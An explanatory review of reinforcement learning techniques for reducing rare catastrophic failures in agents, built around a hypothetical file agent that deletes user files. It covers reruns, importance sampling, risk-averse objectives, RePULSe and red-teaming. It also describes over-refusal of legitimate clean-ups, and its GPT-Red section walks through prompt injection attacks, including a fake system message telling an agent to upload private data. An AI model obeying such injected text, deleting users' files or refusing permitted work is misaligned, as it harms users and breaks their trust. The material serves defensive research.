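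Finding the cause of a failure appears to be harder than recognising progress. *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% for language models identifying the faulty step in Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of agent failures. Newer models may do better. Shah notes that the damage usually happens at a later step than the decision that led to it. For example, the file agent might store a wrong path at command 12 and delete the folder at command 30. A program can easily find command 30, but the correction belongs at command 12. If a grader picks the wrong step, the whole penalty falls on an action that was not at fault.

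Some algorithms avoid a grader by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation. *My FAULT* (2026) criticises one of them, GiGPO, for penalising a failed attempt at every state that a successful attempt also reached. If one of eight attempts deletes files and the other seven begin in the same way, GiGPO still penalises the failed attempt for the early steps it shares with them. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this kind of step-level credit where the return depends mostly on chance events later in the episode. The method needs no extra episodes and improved results on three sets of simulated agent tasks.

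### Rerunning from inside the episode

A rerun directly tests whether a step mattered. The developer restores the situation just before the step, lets the agent continue, and checks whether the outcome changes. Kazemnejad and colleagues applied this idea to language model training in VinePPO. They sampled nine continuations from each step of a mathematical solution and used their average return as the value of that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it.

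The extra sampling made each VinePPO iteration take up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for the one with 1.1 billion. But each update was more effective, so VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one-third for the smaller.

In mathematics, a rerun only has to restore the text so far. An agent also changes files and installs software, so a rerun has to restore those changes too. Zhang shows that comparing two actions from a restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them if the state is exactly the same, both actions are possible there, and both branches continue under the same policy and grader. With only a transcript, hidden differences in the state can make it impossible to tell whether an action helped or harmed.

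In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied reruns to software engineering. For up to four decisions in each episode, they restored the state, made the agent take a different action and let it finish. They used the original return minus the new one as the advantage of the original action. With each method, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 episodes and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues.

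| Method | Computing time (H100 GPU-hours) | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 188 | 36.4% |
| Step-level grader | 233 | 39.1% |
| Reruns | 321 | 41.7% |

When GRPO ran for as long as the rerun method, it reached only 36.7%. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues used the same kind of reruns to replace failed episodes with successful ones instead of to assign credit. With equal computing time, this solved 34.4% of issues, compared with 36.2% for credit assignment and 33.3% for plain GRPO. Better credit assignment therefore seems to help beyond finding more successes. The advantage over GRPO disappeared when reruns took somewhere between two and four times as much computing time.

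In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) restore saved states mainly to find successful continuations of long coding tasks. Their system saves the whole file system and the agent's context after every turn. When both initial attempts at a task fail, the agent reads feedback such as the failing tests, chooses points to resume from, and writes a new first step for each. They trained Qwen3.8-27B.

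| Benchmark | Before training | After GRPO | After training with resumed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

Each training step also took 39.5% less time than with GRPO, because resumed attempts did not repeat earlier work. GRPO left the model worse than before on two of the three benchmarks. Misplaced penalties might have contributed, but the comparison does not isolate their effect, since the resumed attempts also benefited from the test feedback.

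The choice of restart point affects how fast a model learns. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had the model find the first error in its own failed attempt, restart just before it, and learn from several new continuations. On a coding benchmark, the model learned two to three times faster this way than with GRPO or with restarts at random steps. Continuations succeeded nearly twice as often when the text before the restart contained no errors, so the benefit depends on how well the model finds its own mistakes.

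### Using reruns on a rare failure

The methods above target common failures, and two of their features would cause problems for the file agent's developer. Suppose the agent normally writes the correct path but writes a wrong one once in 10,000 episodes. If the developer restarts the failed episode just before that command and samples eight new continuations, there is a 99.92% chance that all eight are safe. None of their scores would then reflect the deletion, so the comparison has to include the original failed attempt.

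The rule for choosing which steps to rerun can also exclude the step at fault. Li and colleagues skip any step where the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of its uncertainty, is below 0.4. A two-way choice that goes wrong once in 10,000 times has an entropy of about 0.001, so the rule would skip it.

However, a developer can locate a failure of this kind with little compute by rerunning only the failed episodes. Continuing from any point before the fault almost always ends safely, and continuing from any point after the deletion never does. The developer can therefore rerun from the middle of the episode, see which half contains the fault, and keep halving. An episode of 40 commands takes at most six reruns, so the 102 deletions in the training run would need about 600, compared with the run's 1,024,000 episodes. The developer can then apply the deletion penalty to one command and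 leave the other 39 with the advantage they would have had without it. If the agent sometimes notices a wrong path before using it, reruns from the same point between the fault and the deletion can end differently, so each point needs several reruns.

Halving fails if an unusual folder name causes the agent to delete files 99% of the time. Nearly every rerun ends in another deletion, so no step appears to matter. The developer has to force a different action at each step instead of letting the agent choose again.

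Shah describes two further difficulties. The first is that rerunning an episode from an early step also redraws every later random choice, so a harmless early step can appear responsible. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a rerun still significantly changes the outcome. The second is that sometimes two steps cause the failure only together, such as writing a wrong path and skipping the check that would have caught it. For these cases Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over all combinations of steps. In an artificial example, this method gave two equally responsible steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step about 0.

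Shah's system does not cover tools whose effects a snapshot cannot undo. A snapshot can restore a deleted folder, but it cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. For those actions, the developer needs a simulated version of the tool, and the rerun is less informative if the simulation is inaccurate.

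## Sampling failures more often than the policy produces them

A developer can use reruns to find the faulty command only after training has sampled a failure, and at a rate of one in a million, the file agent's training run contains about one deletion. The developer can make failures more common in training instead of waiting for one, but must then decide how much each extra failure should count, because deletions are far more common in such a batch than in the agent's normal work.

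### Importance sampling

A *proposal distribution*, q, is a second source of episodes, built to produce failures more often than the policy π does. Importance sampling multiplies each episode's contribution to the update by the weight

w(τ) = π(τ) / q(τ)

Multiplying each episode drawn from q by the weight π(τ)/q(τ) makes it count, on average, exactly as much as it would under π. The average update therefore stays the same, provided that q can produce every episode that contributes to it.

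Suppose q deletes files in half its episodes. A deletion then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and a safe episode has a weight of about 2. A batch of 1,024 episodes contains about 512 deletions, each contributing −0.002 instead of −10. The average per episode is still −0.001. If deletions are the only source of noise, the variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0.32 to 32.

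Ordinary episodes also add noise, which the proposal increases by drawing half as many of them and doubling their weight. The table uses the earlier assumptions that the agent completes 70% of its tasks and that ordinary episodes disturb the deletion parameters as strongly, per unit of advantage, as deletions do.

| Sources of noise | Ratio with ordinary sampling | Ratio with deletions in half the episodes |
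|---|---|---|
| Deletions only | 0.32 | 32 |
| All episodes, D = 10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| All episodes, D = 1,000 | 0.32 | 4.9 |

With a severity of 10, importance sampling does slightly more harm than good here. It helps overall when the penalty is large enough for deletions to cause most of the noise. The developer should also use the importance weights to estimate the baseline. The plain average return of the resampled batch is about −4, and using that as the baseline would give even unfinished tasks a positive advantage.

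Exact weights make each update more reliable, but they do not remove the slowdown described earlier. The average update is unchanged, so the failure rate p still falls by an amount proportional to p² per update, and halving it from 1 in 10,000 still takes about 10,000 updates.

Leaving out the weights removes the slowdown. In the one-parameter model, each batch cuts the failure rate by about 39% for as long as the proposal can keep producing deletions. This amounts to raising a deletion's severity from 10 to 50,000, but it spreads the penalty over 512 examples, so that each one's share is small enough not to be clipped. It also changes the objective. The agent is now trained as if half of all clean-ups ended in disaster, and it may learn to refuse legitimate ones.

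### How a poor proposal makes the estimate worse

A proposal can raise the variance if it undersamples some kinds of failure. Suppose half the agent's deletions come from typed commands and half from scripts. Under the proposal, half of episodes contain a typed deletion, but only one in a million contains a scripted one. A scripted deletion therefore has a weight of 50, and the variance is about 25 times higher than with ordinary sampling. A training run contains about one scripted deletion, compared with 51 without the proposal. In the 36% of runs with none, the estimates look steady but omit half the penalty.

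The simplest protection is to draw half the episodes from the policy itself. No importance weight can then exceed 2, and a kind of failure that the other half misses still appears at least half as often as it would if every episode came from the policy.

Long episodes cause a separate problem because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its decisions. Suppose the agent makes 200 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of an unusual choice, and the proposal raises each chance to 5%. The average squared weight is then about 750, so a batch of 1,024 episodes estimates an average little better than one ordinary episode would. A developer who has already located the faulty command can avoid this problem by changing the probabilities only at that command.

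### Controlling rare events in a simulator

The weights are easiest to calculate when the failure begins with an event in the environment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies events that occur independently of the agent's actions, such as a broken network link or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. It assumes that the developer knows the event's true probability, ε, and can set a different probability, ε̂, in a simulator. The weight is ε/ε̂ when the event happens and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) when it does not, so the developer doesn't need to know anything else about the environment to calculate it.

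Their algorithm starts ε̂ at one half and adjusts it to match the rare event's share of the total value, ignoring signs. The unusual folder name is such an event. If it appears in 1 of 10,000 tasks and always leads to a deletion, the algorithm would settle on showing it in about 0.13% of tasks at D = 10, and in about 59% at D = 10,000. A wrong character sampled by the agent does not qualify, because it is the agent's own action.

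Frank and colleagues used the method to estimate the value of a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) applied the same weights to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, to manage failures in edge computing. In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) applied the idea to policy gradients. Their method improves the policy together with the proposal distribution over conditions such as the wind around a simulated helicopter. They proved that it converges to a locally optimal policy, and in their experiments it learned better and faster than a policy gradient baseline.

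### Training only on critical moments

Another way to reduce the noise is to ignore episodes that carry no information about the failure. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the rarity of dangerous events, combined with the complexity of driving, is the root cause of self-driving cars' safety problems. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once every 100 million miles. Nearly all driving data therefore contain little information about how to avoid one, so the policy gradient has high variance and a low signal-to-noise ratio.

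One approach is to divide the data into normal and critical events and assume that the gradients from normal events average to zero. Replacing those gradients with zero then doesn't change the average update or increase the variance of the updates. If the squared gradients are also equally large on average in normal and critical events, the new variance is at most the old variance multiplied by the share of critical events. If one event in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

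The file agent would gain much less. Removing ordinary episodes from the update to the deletion parameters cuts the variance by a factor of about 22, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.07 to 0.32. The factor is far below 10,000 because a deletion's gradient is much larger than an ordinary episode's. The method only filters the sample, so raising the ratio above 0.32 would require more deletions.

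Nor do ordinary episodes really average to zero across the whole network, since they teach the agent to complete its tasks.

Liu and Feng warn that the critical set must include near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient needs rewards for avoiding a crash as well as penalties for crashing. For the file agent, a near miss might be an episode in which it wrote the wrong path, noticed, and corrected it. A batch of only deletions would give the agent nothing to imitate, and with the batch average as a baseline, all the advantages would be zero. Liu and Feng would also leave out the uninformative parts of critical episodes, such as the driving before another car swerves.

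Their paper offers an analysis but no experiment. It also suggests making the critical events rarer, for example with roadside sensors that detect what the car cannot. A recycle bin is the equivalent for the file agent.

Other researchers make rare failures more common to measure how often a policy fails, rather than to train it. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an adversary that learns to produce rare failures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) learns a proposal distribution for the same kind of measurement. Both methods change the test conditions and keep the policy fixed. This makes the policy's failure rate easier to measure, but the policy doesn't become safer unless someone then trains it on the failures.

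### Averaging only the worst outcomes

A developer who cares more about disasters than typical performance can change the objective to *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return of the worst episodes, such as the worst 1%. According to *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), Tamar and colleagues proposed a policy gradient for this objective in 2015. The algorithm ranks the episodes in a batch, discards those above the cut-off, and learns from the rest.

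With a cut-off of 1%, the file agent learns from about the worst 10 of every 1,024 episodes. If, as before, it leaves 30% of its tasks unfinished and scores 0 on them, then the ten worst episodes all score 0 in the 90% of batches without a deletion. The score at the cut-off is also 0, so no episode falls below it and the update is zero.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) calls this a tail barrier. It also describes a related problem, "blindness to success", in which the algorithm discards the high-return episodes that contain a better strategy. The file agent would have no incentive to finish more tasks, because its successes never fall within the worst 1% of episodes.

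When a deletion appears, it has a much larger effect on the update because the algorithm averages over ten episodes instead of 1,024. In the one-parameter model, this makes the correction about 90 times stronger. The training run then lowers the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 11,000 under the ordinary objective. But the algorithm samples deletions no more often than before. A stricter cut-off does not help either, since a batch would need 10,000 episodes for the worst 0.01% to include even one episode.

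Greenberg and colleagues address this with the Cross-entropy Soft-Risk algorithm. According to Zhao and colleagues, it learns a sampling distribution that imitates the episodes below the cut-off, so more of each batch is useful. It was tested only where the best solution can be calculated or where the developer can freely adjust some condition to produce low returns. A developer can adjust the folder names in a task this way, but can't adjust the agent's own mistakes.

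A milder approach keeps every episode and gives the worse ones more weight. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) rank episodes by return and weight each by its rank. CVaR is the special case in which all the better episodes get zero weight. Under their "pessimistic" weighting, an episode whose return is worse than 99.9% of the others counts about four times as much as the average episode, and the median episode counts 0.88 times as much.

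In six tasks where simulated robots move among obstacles, pessimistic weighting reduced the number of accidents and also improved total reward, perhaps because it kept the agent working on situations it handled badly. Training took 13% longer than with PPO. Each batch contained 30 episodes, so the results concern fairly common accidents. A fourfold weight would make little difference for a one-in-10,000 deletion.

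### Extrapolating from bad episodes to worse ones

When a batch contains too few extreme episodes to average, a developer can estimate the average from moderately bad ones. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, do this in four steps:

1. Choose a cost threshold u that a reasonable number of episodes exceed.
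2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the amounts by which they exceed it. The fit gives a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.
3. Calculate the average cost of the worst episodes from the fitted curve.
4. Change each policy parameter slightly, repeat the estimate, and move the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

If s is the share of episodes above the threshold divided by the share in the tail of interest, the estimate is

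CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

For example, suppose 5% of the file agent's episodes lose more than 10 megabytes of data, and the fit gives σ = 2 and ξ = 0.4. For the worst 0.2% of episodes, s is 25 and the estimated average loss is 35 megabytes. With ξ = 0.8, the estimate would be 172 megabytes, so it depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ, which the developer has to infer from limited data.

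In the first test, each batch had 2,000 episodes and the objective was the average cost of the worst 0.2%. Direct averaging could use only the worst four episodes. The fitted curve used between about 40 and 420, depending on the threshold, and brought the policy closer to the optimum in fewer updates. Its advantage grew as the tail became heavier.

The second test simulated a bank that had sold a 26-week stock option and wanted to limit its worst losses. The policy had one parameter, the share of a particular risk to hedge. A brute-force search with a million simulated price paths for each value found that the best setting was about 0.60. The extrapolating method came closer to that setting than direct averaging did, especially with only 1,000 paths per batch, but neither method converged to it.

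The method needs a separate set of episodes for every parameter, which is impossible for a language model with billions of them, so Davar and colleagues recommend it only for policies with few parameters. It also needs scores that vary by degree. If an episode can only score 1, 0 or −9, a curve fitted to the zeros will not predict the −9.

### Capping the penalty

Making a failure more common in training also allows a smaller penalty for it. The forum post *Online Learning 2* develops a similar idea of Jessica Taylor's. A learner has to choose among several options, called arms, that each earn rewards and carry some risk of catastrophe. It first explores in a setting where catastrophes do no harm, such as a simulation, and then commits to one arm for real use.

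The natural payoff subtracts an enormous penalty for each catastrophe, so payoffs vary over a huge range and a standard algorithm needs a correspondingly huge number of trials. In Taylor's version, the learner also has a guess about which inputs are dangerous for each arm. It samples inputs from that guess and caps the penalty. Taylor proves that an arm that is close to the best in this easier problem is also close to the best in the original. The number of trials depends on the quality of the guess rather than the size of the full penalty.

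Suppose the file agent's developer lists suspicious folder names and draws half the training tasks from the list. The name that triggers deletions makes up a tenth of the list, so about 5% of training episodes end in a deletion. A penalty of 10 then lowers the average reward per episode by 0.5. At the natural rate of 1 in 10,000, the same reduction would require a penalty of 5,000, which many algorithms would clip. The developer still needs a baseline from other tasks, because all eight attempts at a dangerous task may fail.

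The proof relies on the strong assumptions that at least one arm carries no risk and that the guess contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the truly dangerous inputs at least a fixed fraction of their proper weight. According to the post, finding such a guess for every arm may be very difficult. If the developer's list omits the folder name that matters, the cap leaves the agent with almost no reason to avoid the deletion. Another limitation given in the post is that the method fails if the system can escape the simulation, since catastrophes during exploration would then be real.

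### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues tested a learned proposal on language models. Their method, RePULSe, adds a second term to the ordinary policy gradient:

E_π[(r − b) ∇ log π] − α · E_σ[∇ log π]

The first term is REINFORCE with reward r and baseline b. The second lowers the probability of outputs drawn from σ, a *target distribution* made up mostly of bad outputs, and α sets its strength. In the main experiments the target was

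σ(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(−κ·r(y))

An output is common under the target distribution σ if it has a low reward and the current policy is fairly likely to produce it. A larger κ concentrates σ on the outputs with the lowest rewards. As the policy learns, σ changes, so training keeps shifting to the bad outputs that remain most likely.

Nobody can sample from σ directly. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model as the proposal, which can start as a copy of the policy. At each step:

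1. The proposal writes several outputs for each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm weights each output by π(y)·e^(−κ·r(y)) divided by its probability under the proposal, and rescales the weights for each prompt to sum to one.
3. The proposal learns to match the target more closely.
4. The policy writes its own outputs, and one update combines the ordinary reward term with the weighted penalty on the proposal's outputs.

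The proposal's training objective penalizes it for missing any kind of output that the target includes. The more common objective would let the proposal produce only one kind of failure.

The one-parameter model shows why this could avoid the slowdown. Suppose D = 10, κ = 2, α = 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1. As long as deletions dominate the target, the second term lowers the failure rate by about 1% per update, however rare deletions are under the policy. Halving the failure rate takes about 70 updates instead of 10,000. The slowdown returns only when the failure rate nears 1 in 485 million, where safe episodes begin to outweigh deletions in the target. This assumes that the proposal supplies accurate samples.

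The form of the penalty also matters. Zhao and colleagues first tried REINFORCE on the bad outputs, with the average reward of those outputs as the baseline. This raised the probability of outputs that were bad but not the worst, and the policy soon learned to produce them. Zhao and colleagues also avoided unlikelihood, a common alternative that multiplies the penalty on each token by roughly the token's own probability when that is small, so the penalty on a one-in-10,000 token would almost vanish.

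### The toy experiment

Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", using a toxicity classifier for the reward. They counted an output as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. They limited outputs to two tokens so that they could add up the probabilities of all these rare bad outputs instead of estimating the total from samples.

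RLOO and PPO lowered the total probability of bad outputs quickly at first, then barely lowered it further. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and reached a much lower level. All the methods earned nearly the same average reward.

The p² law predicts this pattern, which is the most direct evidence that ordinary policy gradient training stalls on rare failures in a language model. But the experiment was very simple. By the end, the policy typically answered "member member", which satisfied the classifier but was useless as text. With a strong KL penalty, the answers were more natural, and RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than RLOO with a modified reward at similar returns.

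### Tests on two larger models

The other experiments used 20,000 training prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and attempts to elicit harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a threshold, which they chose by reading examples.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
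| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test outputs per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe samples from two models at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep the comparison fair, every method got the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates.

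Even so, it gave a better trade-off between average return and the probability of bad outputs. For the smaller model, the improvement appeared where that probability was already low. Some trade-off is unavoidable because the KL penalty keeps the failure rate of the highest-return policy above zero. The best values of α were usually between 0.1 and 0.2, since higher values reduced the return too much and lower values didn't reduce bad outputs enough.

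One baseline was a version of RePULSe that used the policy itself as the proposal. The full method achieved a better trade-off, which suggests that the learned proposal helped beyond the effect of an extra penalty.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens that provokes a harmful answer. They added ten tokens to each of ten prompts and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers fell below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though for the larger model mainly at higher values of α. This is weak evidence of robustness because, with only ten prompts, one more successful attack raises a model's success rate by ten percentage points.

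The failures in these tests were also more common than one in a million. In another comparison, Zhao and colleagues averaged the rewards of the worst 0.01% of the smaller model's outputs and the worst 0.3% of the larger model's. They chose those shares to give rewards similar to those below the thresholds, which suggests that bad outputs occurred at roughly those rates. Much rarer failures would seldom have appeared among 10,000 or 50,000 test outputs. They also used the same reward model for training and testing, so any harm it failed to detect is missing from both.

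### What would limit RePULSe on the file agent

RePULSe's gains depended on the policy being close to its best possible return, where extra ordinary updates add little. With weaker KL penalties, the policy still had much to learn, and RePULSe fell far behind baselines that trained for twice as many passes over the data. Zhao and colleagues expect it to overtake the baselines with enough computation, but they did not test this. These results favor adding the second term late in training or budgeting for the extra samples.

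More seriously, the proposal has to find a failure before it can learn to produce more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a well-trained starting model may give it little to learn from. If the proposal starts as a copy of the file agent, with a failure rate of one in a million, it will take about a million episodes to produce its first deletion. A graded reward could help by giving partial reward for slightly careless commands, which would lead the proposal towards worse ones. A developer who already has a few recorded deletions could also train the proposal on them first.

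The experiments covered short texts with a single score at the end. A proposal model for an agent would have to run forty commands in a working file system, and the importance weights for such long episodes could vary enormously. The model would also be trained to delete files, so the developer would have to run it in isolation and keep it from being stolen or released. Zhao and colleagues raise the same concern about any capable proposal model.

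RePULSe searches for bad outputs only for the prompts it is given, so it is suited to finding a deletion that can happen on any task. If the deletion depends on an unusual folder name that appears in no training task, the developer has to find that name first.

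## Using red-teaming to supply the missing failures

Red-teaming, unlike RePULSe, changes the prompts or other inputs until the policy fails. A red-teamer working on the file agent might write clean-up tasks with odd folder names, nearly identical paths and misleading notes, and keep adjusting them until the agent deletes the user's files in 20% of attempts. A group of eight attempts at such a task contains at least one deletion 83% of the time, compared with 0.08% at the natural rate of 1 in 10,000.

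| Failure rate on the task | Chance that eight attempts include a failure | Chance that they include both a failure and a safe attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 7.7% |

The right-hand column matters for GRPO and RLOO, which get no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails equally. A red-teamer who looks only for the highest failure rate can therefore produce tasks from which the agent learns very little. Tasks that the agent fails about half the time are more useful.

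In the one-parameter model, with the same settings as before, lowering the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about 7 updates if every task in the batch is of this kind, and about 870 if only one of the 128 is. Halving a rate of 1 in 10,000 took about 10,000 updates. But progress slows again as the agent improves at the new task, and getting from 20% to 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 updates even if that task fills every batch. A fixed list of attacks therefore loses most of its value during training, and the red-teamer has to keep finding tasks on which the current agent still fails often.

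### Four conditions for correcting the deployed agent

These figures concern tasks that a red-teamer wrote. Users will lose fewer files only if four conditions hold:

1. The search reaches the failure. If the agent deletes files because of a space at a particular point in a folder name, the red-teamer has to try a name with a space there.
2. The grader recognises the failure. A grader that sees only the agent's closing report will miss any deletion that the report leaves out.
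3. The cases found share a cause with the cases in deployment. A forged note from an administrator might lead the agent to delete a folder. Training the agent to distrust such notes does not help a user whose folder disappears because the agent mistyped a path.
4. The correction generalises to other cases with the same cause. After training on forty folder names with a misplaced space, the agent may handle spaces correctly everywhere, or only in those forty names.

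### How much of the failure remains

Let s be the share of deployed failures whose causes the search has found, and r the share of those failures that training removes. The share that remains is

1 − s × r

If the search covers 90% of the failures and training removes 99% of those, 10.9% remain. At ten million episodes a day, the file agent's deletions would fall from 1,000 a day to 109. About 100 of the 109 would come from causes the search missed.

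| Share covered by the search | Remaining if training removes 90% of it | Remaining if training removes 99% of it | Remaining if training removes 99.99% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 2% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Although s and r enter the formula in the same way, coverage (s) is usually the tighter limit because a developer can measure r and improve it. Running the trained agent on new variants of the known cases shows how many still fail, and more training can then reduce that number. Nobody can measure s directly, because the missing cases haven't been found.

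A weak grader reduces r. If the grader never recognises 5% of the covered failures, training does not correct them, and the total share of failures that remains rises from 10.9% to 15.4%.

Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many causes both missed. Suppose one team finds 50 causes of deletion, another finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's causes. If it also found 40% of all causes, there are about 100 in total, and the teams together have missed about 30. This estimate doesn't account for how often each cause occurs. It is also too low if both teams tend to find the same easy causes, because the overlap then makes the lists look more complete than they are.

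Automated attackers tend to settle on a few easy kinds of prompt. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) saw this in language models trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that draw harmful answers from another model. It happened even with methods meant to encourage variety. One attacker's sample prompts were three versions of a request to find out where somebody lives.

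Yun and colleagues periodically retrained the target model to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to its original weights. The old attacks no longer earned a reward, so the attacker had to find new ones. This added only 6% to the computing time. They also trained one target model on the ordinary attacker's prompts and another on the new method's prompts. The new method's attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the first model, while the ordinary attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the second.

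The target models had about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the same classifier was used to reward the attackers and to score their attacks as successes or failures. Still, the comparison shows how incomplete a correction can be when it relies on the prompts that one attacker generates most often.

### An early attempt with human attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a system that would almost never fail. Their test case was a story generator that took three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury, and any injury it missed counted as a catastrophe. They trained the classifier on labelled examples rather than with a policy gradient, so the experiment is evidence about searching for failures and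 generalising from them, not about the size of a policy gradient update.

After training a first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier scored as safe. This round supplied 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, which supplied another 12,514.
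- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. This supplied 4,904.

| Measure | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary samples | 2 | 2 |
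| Estimated failure rate of the filtered generator | 3.0 in 100,000 | 2.2 in 100,000 |

Attacks came to take twice as long, but the failure rate on ordinary stories did not noticeably change. The 95% intervals for the two rates were 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6 per 100,000. Each estimate rests on only two misses, so the test could not have detected even a halving of the rate. It therefore neither shows nor rules out a benefit for ordinary use. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low failure rate to a very strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, rather than to the attacks.

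The contractors also limited the search because they tended to write borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers. When the researchers used the same tool with different tactics, they found more blatant failures that described injuries directly. Borderline cases are also harder to grade. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial test passages but only 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

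Ziegler and colleagues also tried unsuccessfully to train a language model as the attacker. They had no automatic way to tell whether a passage really contained an injury, so they rewarded the attacker for passages that two classifiers disagreed on. The attacker often produced harmless passages that one classifier wrongly flagged, and its output lacked variety.

The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues think many of its failures came from limited ability. A larger model would probably make fewer of those mistakes.

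### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a much larger scale (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It looks mainly for *prompt injections*, pieces of text that lead a model to follow instructions it should ignore. In an indirect injection, the text is in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a file. For example, a search result might contain a fake system message with instructions to upload private data.

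GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which an attacker and a set of defender models train against each other. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack, and a goal, such as making the defender delete everything from the root directory.
2. The attacker tries out different attacks on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final version.
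3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The system inserts the attack into the defender's episode and lets the defender continue from that point.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting and completing its original task.
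6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

A defender rewarded for completing the task gets less reward if it refuses everything, which would otherwise be an easy way to resist attacks. A developer training the file agent on tasks where deletion is wrong should likewise include very similar tasks where deletion is right.

Self-play also keeps failures common. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a tactic and rose when the attacker found a new one. Defenders trained this way were more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. This is better evidence for self-play than comparisons between successive GPT models, which also differ in other ways.

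In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against several defenders with different strengths made it search for each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine fixed defenders and trying each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, so the attacker was not relying on one trick that worked on every defender.

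OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026) announces GPT-Red, a red-teaming system. OpenAI started it from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. The post reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios based on a 2025 prompt injection competition, while human attackers broke it in 13%.

### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For some of the tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area of use out of training, along with all of agentic coding, where an agent works on software with access to files and tools.

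| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | Resisted over 50% of attacks, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New GPT-Red attacks on the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks recorded in the competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
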